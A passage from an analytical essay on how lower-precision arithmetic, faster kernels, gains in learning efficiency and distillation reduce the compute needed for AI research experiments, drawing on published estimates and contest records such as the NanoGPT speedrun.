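Gains can exceed the ceiling of 1/u because MFU counts the operations that ordinary matrix multiplication would need. Methods that need fewer operations can therefore score above 100%. *FalconGEMM* (2026) reports practical versions that exceed the chips' nominal peak. These methods had rarely been worth using in production because they lacked efficient implementations.

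### How lower precision raises the peak

Chips work faster on numbers with fewer digits. Most training used to store each number in 16 bits, using the BF16 format. H100 chips can multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast, and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips have a 4-bit format, NVFP4, that is at least twice as fast as 8-bit. Lower precision therefore raises the chip's peak speed, so a developer can gain more than a factor of 1/u, where u is measured against the BF16 peak.

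Lower-precision arithmetic also makes utilization figures hard to compare. DeepSeek-V3 training on H100s ran at 368 trillion operations per second per chip in 8-bit arithmetic, according to the Megatron Core paper. That is 37% of the chip's 16-bit (BF16) peak but only 19% of its 8-bit peak. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) measures its 4-bit runs against the BF16 peak, so a run could in principle exceed 100% utilization.

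Four bits can represent very few numbers. Apart from the sign, NVFP4 has only the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so each small block of numbers shares a scale factor that stretches or shrinks this range. Rounding errors could still push training in a consistent direction, so developers round some values at random. For example, 2.25 becomes 2 three times out of four and 3 the rest of the time, so the average is still 2.25.

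Training in 4-bit precision works at a large scale. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a 12-billion-parameter model trained in this format on 10 trillion tokens closely matched an 8-bit version. The following year, NVIDIA used the format to train a 550-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). To estimate how much the low precision raised the loss, NVIDIA took copies of the model at three points in training, switched them to BF16 and trained them on another 74 billion tokens. On average, the 4-bit model's loss was less than 0.4% higher than the copies'.

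Though small, that is equivalent to losing about 8% of the compute at Qiu and colleagues' scaling exponent of 0.05. The speedup has to be larger than that to be worthwhile, and so far it is much smaller than the chips' peak speeds suggest. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports that training a 4-billion-parameter model was about 20% faster in NVFP4 than in BF16. If the same 8% penalty applied, the net gain would be about 11%.

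Amdahl's law helps explain the small speedup. If 4-bit multiplication is four times as fast but the whole run is only 1.2 times as fast, the work that sped up must have taken only about 22% of the original running time, ignoring the time needed to convert numbers between formats. The Dory developers used 4-bit numbers only for certain matrix multiplications and kept the stored parameters and the optimizer's records at higher precision. NVIDIA kept the last 15% of Nemotron's layers at higher precision, along with the attention projections and several other parts. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared recipes on models with 8 and 30 billion parameters and found that such exceptions are necessary to preserve accuracy at scale.

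Limited on-chip memory can also keep attention kernels from using a chip's extra arithmetic speed. Nvidia's B300 has 1.5 times the GB200's peak speed for 4-bit arithmetic, but no more of the on-chip memory that attention needs. In one test in *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026), the B300 was slightly slower, at 2,945 trillion operations a second against the GB200's 2,998 trillion.

With a fixed stock of chips, the gains from lower precision also have a hard limit, because each chip's circuits support only certain number formats. A developer that owned only H100s could move from 16 bits to 8, but going to 4 bits would not make its arithmetic any faster, since an H100 has no 4-bit circuits.

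### What AI systems have found

Kernel work suits automated research because a computer can quickly check whether a new kernel is correct and measure its speed. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system in which language models propose programs, automatic tests score them, and the models build on the best ones. The system found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in Google's Gemini models, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

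Amdahl's law implies that the kernel took only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. AlphaEvolve also sped up a FlashAttention kernel by as much as 32.5%, though Google DeepMind did not report the effect on training. A scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's chips but gave no new figure for Gemini's training. It reported that the payments company Klarna had used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest Transformer models. Klarna's code had probably been optimized much less than Google's, which would leave more room for improvement. The announcement doesn't say how much of the doubling came from using the chips better.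 Some of it may have come from changes to the model, since the model's quality also improved.

OpenAI reported larger gains, but in serving models to customers. *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (July 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the kernels used for serving. Together with the model's other kernel improvements, this cut serving costs by 20%, which means 1.25 times as much output for the same money. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran hundreds of experiments to improve its own speculative decoding, and token generation became more than 15% more efficient. OpenAI reported no gain in training speed.

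### Why serving gains are larger than training gains

Speculative decoding reduces a kind of waste that occurs when a model generates text but not in pretraining. The model produces one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again. The reading takes much longer than the arithmetic, so most of the chip's arithmetic capacity is idle. To use that capacity, a small draft model guesses the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in one reading of its parameters. Beam's draft model proposes seven tokens at a time and makes generation 1.9 to 3 times as fast.

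In pretraining, the whole text is available from the start, so upcoming tokens don't have to be guessed before the model can process them together. The model already processes thousands of tokens each time the chip reads its parameters.

Lower precision also raised output more in serving than in training. Serving Beam in NVFP4 instead of BF16 on eight chips raised output per chip at least 2.4-fold at a set speed for each user, compared with a gain of about 20% in Dory's training. A 4-bit parameter takes a quarter as long to read from memory as a 16-bit one, which matters most when reading is the bottleneck. DeepSeek's method of overlapping communication with computation made inference 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as it was with unfused versions, but *DeepSeek-V4* gives no equivalent figure for training.

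More efficient serving can help reinforcement learning, which needs rollouts. It could also help other experiments by freeing chips. If a company used 30% of its compute to serve customers and the rest for R&D, serving those customers with 20% less compute would free 6% of its total, enough to increase its R&D compute by about 9%. But OpenAI writes that demand is growing faster than its capacity, so it may prefer to use the freed chips to serve more customers.

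### Which gains reach experiments

A faster kernel for matrix multiplication or attention usually speeds up both experiments and the frontier run, since they use the same kinds of layers on the same chips. How many useful experiments this adds depends on κ, as it does for better algorithms. If κ is 1, as in Whitfill and Wu's second model, it adds none. If κ is 0.78, the first estimate from Barnett's data, raising utilization from 40% to 100% everywhere would add only about 22% more useful experiments.

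Gains that help only small runs don't have this problem, because they leave the frontier run unchanged. Small runs avoid some of the waste of large ones, since they need little communication between chips and rarely fail. During Beam's pretraining, the 6,144 chips needed a restart about every five hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a test on 64 chips would run for almost three weeks between failures. So better fault recovery and faster links between racks mostly help the frontier run.

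But very small models can leave the chips underused. Neurograf's smallest model had a utilization of 12.4%, the lowest of the five in its family, because each step contained so little arithmetic that starting kernels and synchronizing the four chips took up most of the time. A developer might avoid this by training several small models on a chip at once. Raising that model's utilization to 48%, the level of the next larger model, would have allowed almost four times as many runs of its size. But it would have saved only about 3% of the project's 5,682 chip-hours, because the run took only about 220 of them.

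The same kernel improvement can also speed up one model more than another. In *ForgeTrain* (2026), which used AI to write training software, the core attention calculation made up 26.5% of the operations in a model with 130 million parameters and 18.8% in one with 500 million. By Amdahl's law, a faster attention kernel would probably speed up the smaller model more.

Kernels can also slow down research into new architectures. Engineers tune kernels for a particular design, so a new design has to run on generic ones at first. If these are half as fast, every test of the new design takes twice as many chip-hours. A researcher who compares training times instead of operations may reject a good idea because nobody has written a fast kernel for it. Existing kernels also influenced Beam's design. Earlier versions used attention heads of size 256, but FlashAttention-4 had a bug at that size on the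 new chips. Reflection switched to 128, which more kernels supported, and found no loss of quality. It says the switch also let its experiments resume sooner.

Low precision can distort comparisons too. A discovery that makes training 1.2 times as efficient lowers the loss by 0.9%, and training in 4 bits can raise it by nearly half that much. If the new method is more sensitive to rounding than the old one, testing in 4 bits could hide much of its benefit.

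Faster ways of writing kernels would therefore help experiments more than the speed of any one kernel suggests. DeepSeek's engineers write most of their kernels in TileLang, a specialized language, partly so they can try new forms of attention quickly. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimize a kernel from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments. If automated researchers could write a good kernel for every architecture they wanted to test, new architectures could run nearly as efficiently as familiar ones.

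## Gains from learning more per operation, and their ceiling

A *learning-efficiency gain* reduces the number of operations a model needs to learn the same thing. Utilization has a known maximum, but nobody knows the minimum number of operations a model needs to learn to write English or fix a program. If better methods are to keep increasing the number of experiments a fixed stock of chips can run, most of the increase will have to come from learning-efficiency gains.

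### How a model can learn more from each operation

Much of a Transformer's compute goes into its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. In an ordinary feed-forward layer, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts layer divides the parameters into many smaller networks, called experts. For each token, a small network called a router scores the experts, sends the token only to the few with the highest scores, and combines their outputs.

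Suppose a layer has 64 experts with 100 million parameters each, and the router picks four for each token. The layer has 6.4 billion parameters, but each token uses only 400 million. At six operations per parameter, training takes 2.4 billion operations per token instead of 38.4 billion. The chips still need enough memory for all 64 experts.

The real saving is much less than sixteenfold, because the layer doesn't learn as much as an ordinary layer with 6.4 billion parameters would. The fair comparison is with an ordinary model that reaches the same loss. On that basis, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts the gain from mixture-of-experts at two- to threefold, though *Towards Greater Leverage* found that the gain grows with scale.

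A better optimizer makes more progress per training step for about the same amount of computation, so the run needs fewer steps. Changes to the training recipe can have the same effect. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes a run that uses 262,144 tokens of web text for each parameter update. Some web documents have up to 70,000 tokens, so a single document could supply a quarter of the tokens in a step and bias the update toward its own quirks. The fix was to give each of the eight chips the first 2,048 tokens of at least 16 different documents. No document then supplies more than 1% of the tokens in a step, which makes the updates less noisy.

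### Estimates of the yearly rate

Anson Ho and colleagues measured how fast such gains accumulate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) by fitting a formula to 231 models released from 2012 to 2023. The formula relates performance to model size, amount of training text and date. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain per year that people usually round to three. The 95% confidence interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives a range of two- to sixfold, but when Ho recalculated the interval with newer data, its upper end rose to 64-fold.

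*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Ho also led, combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale and modeled each model's score as

capability = k · ln(F) + b

F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The researchers estimated k from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models within each generation differ in size but share a training recipe. Their estimates of k averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

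In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) measured capability by METR's time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that an AI agent completes half the time. The horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. Within a model family, the horizon was roughly proportional to training compute raised to the power 0.454, so effective compute must have grown about 14-fold a year. Physical compute grew roughly fourfold a year, which leaves about 3.5-fold for software.

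Epoch AI also lists a 2025 estimate by Aaron Scher of how quickly the compute needed for fixed levels of capability fell. Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year is Ho's judgment from February 2026, based on all this evidence.

| Estimate | Basis | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Formula fitted to 231 models | about 3× | 1.5–64× (95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Capability scale from 38 benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× across model families |
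| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of tasks that agents complete | 3.5× | 1.9–37× (95%) |
| Scher | Falling compute at fixed capability | 16× | 2–200× (80%, around a best guess of 20×) |
| Ho (2026) | Judgment | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

### Why the ranges are so wide

Developers often don't publish how much compute they used, and few benchmarks stay useful for long, so each estimate relies on few models. Comparing a single pair of models can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Extending that rate over twelve months gives a gain of 5¹², or about 244 million times.

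The statistical estimates also depend on k, the estimated effect of compute on progress. If k is lower, better software must explain more of the progress. The LLaMA 2 models give a k of 0.20 and a fourfold yearly software gain, while the LLaMA 3.1 models give a k of 0.12 and a twentyfold gain. The *Rosetta Stone* researchers distrust the higher figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. The estimate from time horizons has a similar weakness, since its slope comes from only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

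Ho's 2024 formula also assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time, which he now calls "clearly false". According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill argued that, because of this, the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability, while improvements shared by all developers came to only 7.5-fold over the period it studied. If the more efficient developers release more of the later models in a dataset, differences between developers look like progress over time.

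Ho finds his own estimate of tenfold a year hard to explain by changes in algorithms. It implies a gain of about a millionfold over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models have broadly similar designs. Better data and gains that grow with scale could explain much of the discrepancy, but he isn't sure their effects are large enough.

### Why experiments get cheaper more slowly

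Even a precise estimate of efficiency gains in released models could be wrong for experiments. The released models grew every year, so the estimates include gains that appear only at large scale. They also include benchmark progress that came from training data resembling the test questions. Such data doesn't reduce the compute a researcher needs to compare two optimizers by their loss on the same web text.

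Image recognition shows how much the choice of target can matter. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. Efficiency therefore doubled every 16 months, or grew about 1.7-fold a year. Erdil and Besiroglu later fitted a statistical model to image classifiers and found a doubling time of nine months (95% interval of 4 to 25 months), or growth of about 2.5-fold a year.

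Davidson and Houlden, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), attribute the difference to growing hardware. Researchers with more chips each year can find methods that suit the new scale, and a test with a fixed target leaves out most of those methods. The interval is wide, so the gap could also be statistical noise. But a fixed target is the right way to measure how much less compute the same experiment now needs.

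### The NanoGPT speedrun

A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun measures this directly. Contestants train a small language model on eight H100 chips and try to reach a loss of 3.28 on web text as fast as possible. A 124-million-parameter model built like the smallest GPT-2 has about that loss. Every record comes with its code, so anyone can see what changed.

In an April note, METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. One eight-chip machine could do 32 such runs a day at the start and about 1,000 by the end. This is the purest case of Davidson's argument, with a fixed target and a κ of 0.

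The speedup was about 6.5-fold a year, but much of it came from catching up with existing techniques. METR sorted the records by where their ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, and adapted techniques by a further factor of 3. Ideas invented for the contest contributed only a factor of 1.6 in almost two years, or about 1.3 a year. Most of the gains were also fairly easy to find. Records that METR classed as shallow or moderate contributed a factor of about 21, and the deeper ones, including Muon, contributed about 1.5.

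Progress was also uneven. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) notes that contestants achieved little between January and August 2025 and then broke records regularly from September on. The record also leaves out failed attempts, so it doesn't show how much compute the contestants used to find these savings.

A longer period gives a better estimate of the underlying rate. Cunningham and colleagues report a 700-fold fall in training time on fixed hardware since GPT-2, which combines gains from learning more per operation with gains from using the chips better.

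### Separating learning from better use of chips

The 700-fold figure, rounded from 707, comes from an analysis by Whitfill. Hans Gundlach, who led the experiments on Transformers and LSTMs, made a separate analysis in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*. According to METR, both found that the number of operations needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year. That compounds to a factor of 27 to 41 over seven years. If Whitfill's total is right, the remaining factor of 17 to 26 must have come from performing the operations faster.

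Gundlach's total, which measures cost, is only about 75. Gundlach estimated the contribution of better chip use up to 2024 by starting from the cost of training the largest GPT-2 in 2019, about $43,000 to $50,000. By 2024 hardware had become about ten times cheaper per operation, and the researcher Andrej Karpathy reproduced the model with a third as many operations. Those two changes would have reduced the cost to between $1,430 and $1,670. Karpathy spent $672, and Gundlach attributes the remaining factor, roughly 2.25, mostly to better use of the chips. The inputs are so uncertain that the true factor could be negligible or fairly large.

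Within the contest, Gundlach finds that better chip use contributed a factor of only 1.1, because the starting code was already well optimized. This seems low, since *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* mentions a 9% speedup from one software update in 2024, which alone would account for nearly all of that factor. Gundlach used AI tools to estimate the operations in each record, so some gains may be in the wrong category.

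A third breakdown concerns nanochat, Karpathy's small language model. In a January 2026 post that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy calculated that matching GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests now cost about $73, down from $43,000, or 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* offers a rough guess at what produced the saving:

| Analysis | Total gain | Cheaper chips | Better use of chips | Fewer operations |
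|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill, training time | 707× | excluded | 17–26× | 27–41× |
| Gundlach, cost | about 75× | apparently excluded | about 2.5× | about 28× |
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, cost of nanochat | 600× | 6× | 2.5× | 40× (5× from learning methods, 8× from data) |

The analyses give roughly similar figures in the last column, although only the nanochat figure explicitly includes gains from better data. Their figures for the use of chips differ about tenfold, probably because they have different starting points. Software from 2019 would waste most of an H100's speed, because it lacks FlashAttention and may not use the chip's fast 16-bit arithmetic. An analysis that assumes the same hardware throughout counts fixing this as a large gain. But OpenAI trained GPT-2 on chips that suited its software better, so an analysis that starts from the actual cost counts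 much of the same improvement as cheaper hardware.

For small experiments, learning efficiency seems to have improved about 1.6-fold a year, close to the 1.5-fold that Cunningham and colleagues give for small-scale pretraining. That is well below every central estimate from released models. Even 1.6-fold could be too high for ordinary research, because contestants tune their code to one model and one target. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, expects that some of the tricks won't work at larger scales. But over a modest increase in model size, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the gain from the contest's improvements stayed nearly the same.

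### How far learning efficiency could go

Humans show that learning can take much less compute than training an AI model does. Davidson and Houlden use this to work out roughly how much more efficient training could become. They estimate that a lifetime of human learning takes about 10²⁴ operations, and assume that training the first AI able to fully automate AI research will take 10²⁸, which is 10⁴ times as many. Because both numbers are so uncertain, they use a range of 10² to 10⁶ for this factor.

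They then ask how much better than a human brain a learning system could be:

| Source of improvement | Possible gain |
|---|---|
| Much more data for a brain of the same size | 10–100,000× |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3–10× |
| Better-quality data | 3–300× |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100× |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3–10× |
| A better learning algorithm | 3–30× |
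| Better coordination among AI systems | 3–10× |

Multiplied together, these gains come to between about 10⁴ and 10¹⁴. Davidson and Houlden lower the top figure to 10¹⁰ because some of the gains may overlap. Including the distance to human learning gives a total of 10⁶ to 10¹⁶. They call the uncertainty massive and say the estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork.

The largest item in the table depends on applying the Chinchilla rule, which is about 20 tokens of text per parameter, to the brain. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, and Davidson and Houlden assume that it takes in one data point a second for 30 years, or about 10⁹. By the Chinchilla rule, that is about two million times too little data, and a smaller brain with more data could learn as much with 10,000 to 100,000 times less compute. But the rule comes from experiments on Transformers, and Davidson and Houlden acknowledge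 that the brain might follow a completely different one. Counting one data point a second is also arbitrary, since the eyes alone take in far more than one word's worth of information each second.

Other steps in the argument are weak too. A language model starts from random parameters, while a newborn's brain has the benefit of evolution, which the 10²⁴ operations of lifetime learning don't include. Two of the items concern better data, which may take a lot of compute to produce. Better coordination would make a group of AI systems more capable without reducing the compute needed to train any of them.

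The biggest problem with applying Davidson and Houlden's estimate to experiments is that it describes how much capability could rise with training compute held constant, not how much less compute a model of *fixed* capability could need. They mean that software could raise capability as much as 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ times more training compute would. The March 2026 speedrun record took eight H100s 86 seconds, enough for at most about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations at their peak 16-bit speed. Dividing that by 10¹⁰ would leave 7 × 10⁷ operations, less than a tenth of what the same model needs to train on a single token.

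So the limit on reducing the compute a small test needs is much closer than the limit on improving a frontier model. The number of experiments depends on the closer limit, because efficiency gains don't allow any more experiments if tests have to keep up with frontier models.

It is unclear from past progress how much room for improvement is left. Davidson and Houlden concede that the gains they describe are far larger than any on record; the largest they cite is a hundredfold improvement in training GPT-2 over three years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that researchers usually get close to the best possible efficiency quickly. It says that changes to the core learning method, apart from the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, have probably improved efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. Gundlach thinks several more orders of magnitude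 of improvement are possible even for a model like the one in the speedrun, especially if contestants could make larger changes to its architecture.

Progress in other kinds of software has slowed in some cases and stayed steady in others. The number of operations needed to multiply two large matrices grows as a power of their width. Mathematicians lowered the exponent from 2.81 to 2.38 between 1969 and 1990, but the six improvements since 2010 lowered it by only 0.0024 in total, according to METR. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year on fixed hardware since 2013 without slowing down.

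Davidson and Houlden's range for the gain from catching up with human learning starts at 100-fold, far more than the two- or threefold gain left in utilization. At 1.6-fold a year, however, a 100-fold gain would take about ten years.

### What happens when utilization runs out

Learning and utilization gains multiply, so when a developer makes both, the chip time its experiments need falls faster than it would from either alone. In Whitfill's analysis, each contributed about 1.6-fold a year, for a total of about 2.5-fold. If utilization can improve by only another factor of 2.5, it will reach that limit in about two years at that pace, and the total yearly gain will fall to 1.6-fold. Seven years from now, training on the same chips would be about 67 times faster than today, instead of about 700 times. In Gundlach's analysis, the slowdown would be mild because better use of the chips added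 only about 14% a year.

The slowdown is more severe when an experiment has two necessary parts whose costs add up. Cunningham and colleagues write this as

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two parts. Amdahl's law applies here too. If an experiment takes 100 chip-hours, split equally between the two parts, making one part 100 times as efficient only reduces the total to 50.5 chip-hours. The speedrun may be approaching this limit. Its measured time includes loading data and preparing kernels, and Gundlach expects these to matter more as runs get shorter.

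Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts" when AI systems do the research. AI will probably help most where checking its results takes little compute, as in making inference faster, and less in designing architectures, where checking takes more. Automated researchers may therefore use up the gains with the lowest ceilings first. A developer's experiments could become cheaper very quickly for a year or two, and then only as fast as the developer finds ways for models to learn more from each operation.

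## Distillation and better data as compute borrowed from stronger models

In *distillation*, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student needs far fewer operations than it would need alone, because training the teacher has already used compute to extract much of what the student has to learn. A developer that owns a strong model can therefore get capable small models for its experiments with little additional compute. The overall saving depends on whether the teacher's compute is counted.

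### How a student learns from a teacher

In ordinary pretraining, the model reads the start of a text and gives every possible next token a probability. Training then raises the probability of the token that came next. If the text is "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the model learns only that "Canberra" was right. A teacher model might give "Canberra" 90%, "Sydney" 6% and "seven" almost nothing. A student model trained to match these probabilities also learns that "Sydney" is a much more reasonable mistake than "seven". This extra information is one common explanation of why distillation works, though Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues write in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) that researchers haven't agreed on an explanation.

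Many developers can't see a teacher model's output probabilities, for instance when the teacher is a rival's product. They can still collect worked answers from it and train the student model to predict those answers token by token.

A student trained on the teacher's text sees only the situations that the teacher gets into. If the teacher never makes an arithmetic slip in the second line of a solution, the student never learns how to recover from one. On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write its own attempts. The teacher reads each attempt and gives a probability to every token in it, and the student receives a penalty for each token:

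penalty = ln(student's probability) − ln(teacher's probability)

If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 1%, the penalty is ln 50, or 3.9. If they agree, it is zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes a small model that treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. The teacher penalized the phrases where the reasoning went wrong. It didn't penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from what came before. Reinforcement learning would have given the whole attempt a single score, without showing where the mistake was.

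Developers often use both methods. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes training small models first on text from teachers and then on-policy.

### What distillation costs

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, compares on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning. Both started from the same model with 8 billion parameters, which had already learned from teachers' text. The scores are for AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students:

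| Further training | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 64 attempts | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 90.0% | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 90.0% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 93.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation gave the better result for a tenth of the GPU-hours, not counting what it took to train the teacher.

In a similar experiment, Thinking Machines Lab raised a model's AIME score from 60% to 70% by on-policy distillation, using about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations, half of them by the teacher. Training on more of the teacher's text instead would have taken about nine times as many operations if the text already existed, and about 30 times as many if the teacher had to generate it first. Both ratios depend on extrapolating a trend from 400,000 training problems to 2 million.

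On-policy distillation takes more compute per example than training on existing text, because the student has to write each attempt. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that its benefits stopped growing after about 120 training steps. In *Lightning OPD*, Wu, Han and Cai made the process about four times as fast by computing the teacher's probabilities in advance, so the teacher doesn't have to run during training. They report that an 8-billion-parameter model reached 69.9% on AIME 2024 in 30 GPU-hours. The method requires the same teacher at both stages of training.

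Thinking Machines Lab reports its largest compute saving from an experiment in which the teacher and student began as the same model. The researchers improved one copy with 70 steps of reinforcement learning and then used it to teach an untouched copy, which caught up in fewer than 10 steps and with 50 to 100 times less compute. Their explanation is that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to search for a strategy that works, while the student only has to copy it.

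But the search still took compute. If the reinforcement learning used 100 units and the distillation 1 or 2, the first student required 101 or 102 in total. The developer also didn't need that student, since it could have copied the teacher's file. Distillation is useful when the new model differs from the teacher, for example in size or architecture.

### Who pays for the teacher

Suppose an experiment costs 100 units if the model learns from scratch and 3 if it learns from a teacher, and that the teacher cost 10,000 to train. Leaving aside the cost of running the teacher, the totals are:

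| Number of experiments | From scratch | With a teacher trained for the purpose | With a teacher that already exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10,003 | 3 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,030 | 30 |
| 104 | 10,400 | 10,312 | 312 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 13,000 | 3,000 |

Each distilled experiment saves 97 units of compute, so it takes about 103 experiments (10,000 / 97) to save as much compute as training the teacher used. A company that trained the teacher to sell it has already spent those 10,000 units, so it saves compute from the first experiment.

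Running the teacher isn't free, though. A simplified version of the cost formula that Busbridge and colleagues use is:

total operations ≈ 6 · P_S · D_S + 2 · P_T · D_S + 6 · P_T · D_T

P_S and P_T are the numbers of parameters in the student and the teacher, D_S is the number of tokens the student learns from, and D_T is the number the teacher learned from. The first term is the compute for training the student, the second for running the teacher on the student's text, and the third for training the teacher. If the teacher already exists, the third term disappears. But the second is larger than the first whenever the teacher has more than three times as many parameters as the student. If it has 30 times as many, running the teacher takes ten times as much compute as training the student. The experiment that took 3 units of compute then takes 33, and the saving falls from 33-fold to threefold.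 If the developer stores the teacher's outputs and uses them in 100 experiments, the compute per experiment drops to 3.3 units.

Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, tested distillation for pretraining with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. When they counted the compute used to train the teacher and made only one student, ordinary training always gave a better model for the same total compute. When the teacher already existed, distillation gave a better model until ordinary training caught up at a certain amount of compute, which was higher for larger students.

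They also found that a stronger teacher can produce a worse student, because the student can't imitate it well. So the small models used in experiments won't necessarily improve each time the frontier model does.

Published figures for training compute usually leave out the teacher model's compute. The classic example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, Google's language model BERT, and took 3% as much compute to train. Epoch AI points out that when researchers measure software progress from such figures, they count the omitted compute as an efficiency gain.

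### Why the strongest model gains less

A developer training the most capable model in the world has no stronger model to distill. If the largest run so far used 10²⁵ operations, distillation can reproduce the resulting model's abilities with less compute, but as Epoch AI notes, it can't turn another 10²⁵ operations into a better model. Distillation therefore raises efficiency much more at the scale of experiments (a_e) than at the frontier (a_f), whereas the Transformer raised it much more at the frontier.

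The near-frontier objection is weak against a gain of this kind. The number of useful experiments changes in proportion to a_e / a_f^κ. If distillation cuts the compute needed for test models to a tenth (a_e = 10) and leaves the frontier run's compute unchanged (a_f = 1), a developer that could run 900 experiments can run 9,000, whatever the value of κ.

However, the developer can make this jump only once. When all suitable experiments use a teacher, further savings have to come from better distillation methods or better teachers. Better teachers come from frontier runs, so a_e then rises roughly in step with a_f, and κ matters again.

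The rule that frontier models have no teacher has partial exceptions. Busbridge and colleagues trained some students that outperformed their teachers. Epoch AI's Anson Ho thinks OpenAI may have partly distilled its reasoning model o3 from GPT-4.5. According to VESSL AI, an AI infrastructure company, the developers of DeepSeek-V4 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash each trained several specialists from one original model and then combined their skills in one student. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes self-distillation, which needs no separate teacher. For example, a model can think about a problem at length and then learn to give the resulting answer quickly.

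These methods can raise a_f, but the developer has to spend compute on the specialists or the extra thinking, which it may not otherwise have needed.

### What researchers can test on a distilled model

Distilled models are most useful for experiments on the later stages of training, because a weak model fails too often to learn much from reinforcement learning. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* lists AIME 2024 scores of 0.9% for an ordinary model with 1.5 billion parameters and 28.9% for a model of the same size distilled from DeepSeek's R1. If each model made 16 attempts at each of 48 equally hard problems, the first would solve only about 6 of them at least once, and the second would solve nearly all 48. A researcher could compare two reinforcement learning methods on the second model and hope to see a difference. Distilled models are useful for experiments on agents for the same reason.

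Experiments with distilled models can lead to wrong conclusions about training from scratch. Suppose one architecture learns faster than another from raw text, but both are equally good at imitating a teacher. A distillation experiment would show no difference between them, even though the first would be better for a frontier run, which has no teacher. Busbridge and colleagues also found that ordinary training overtakes distillation when there is enough compute, so the two follow different curves, and a researcher can't use one to extrapolate the other.

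Distillation can also distort experiments on later training. In the Qwen3 comparison, reinforcement learning made the model more reliable but didn't increase the share of problems it could solve in 64 attempts, whereas distillation increased that share. A new method for discovering strategies might therefore look useless on a student that had already copied those strategies from its teacher. Thinking Machines Lab also cites evidence that students trained on a teacher's text can pick up the teacher's confident style without its accuracy.

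So distillation reduces the compute needed for only some experiments. Pretraining and mid-training took 76% of the development hours for Olmo 3. If a similar project used distillation to cut the hours for all its other experiments by a factor of ten, its total development hours would fall by about 22%. Companies that now do more reinforcement learning would save more.

### Data that a stronger model wrote or chose

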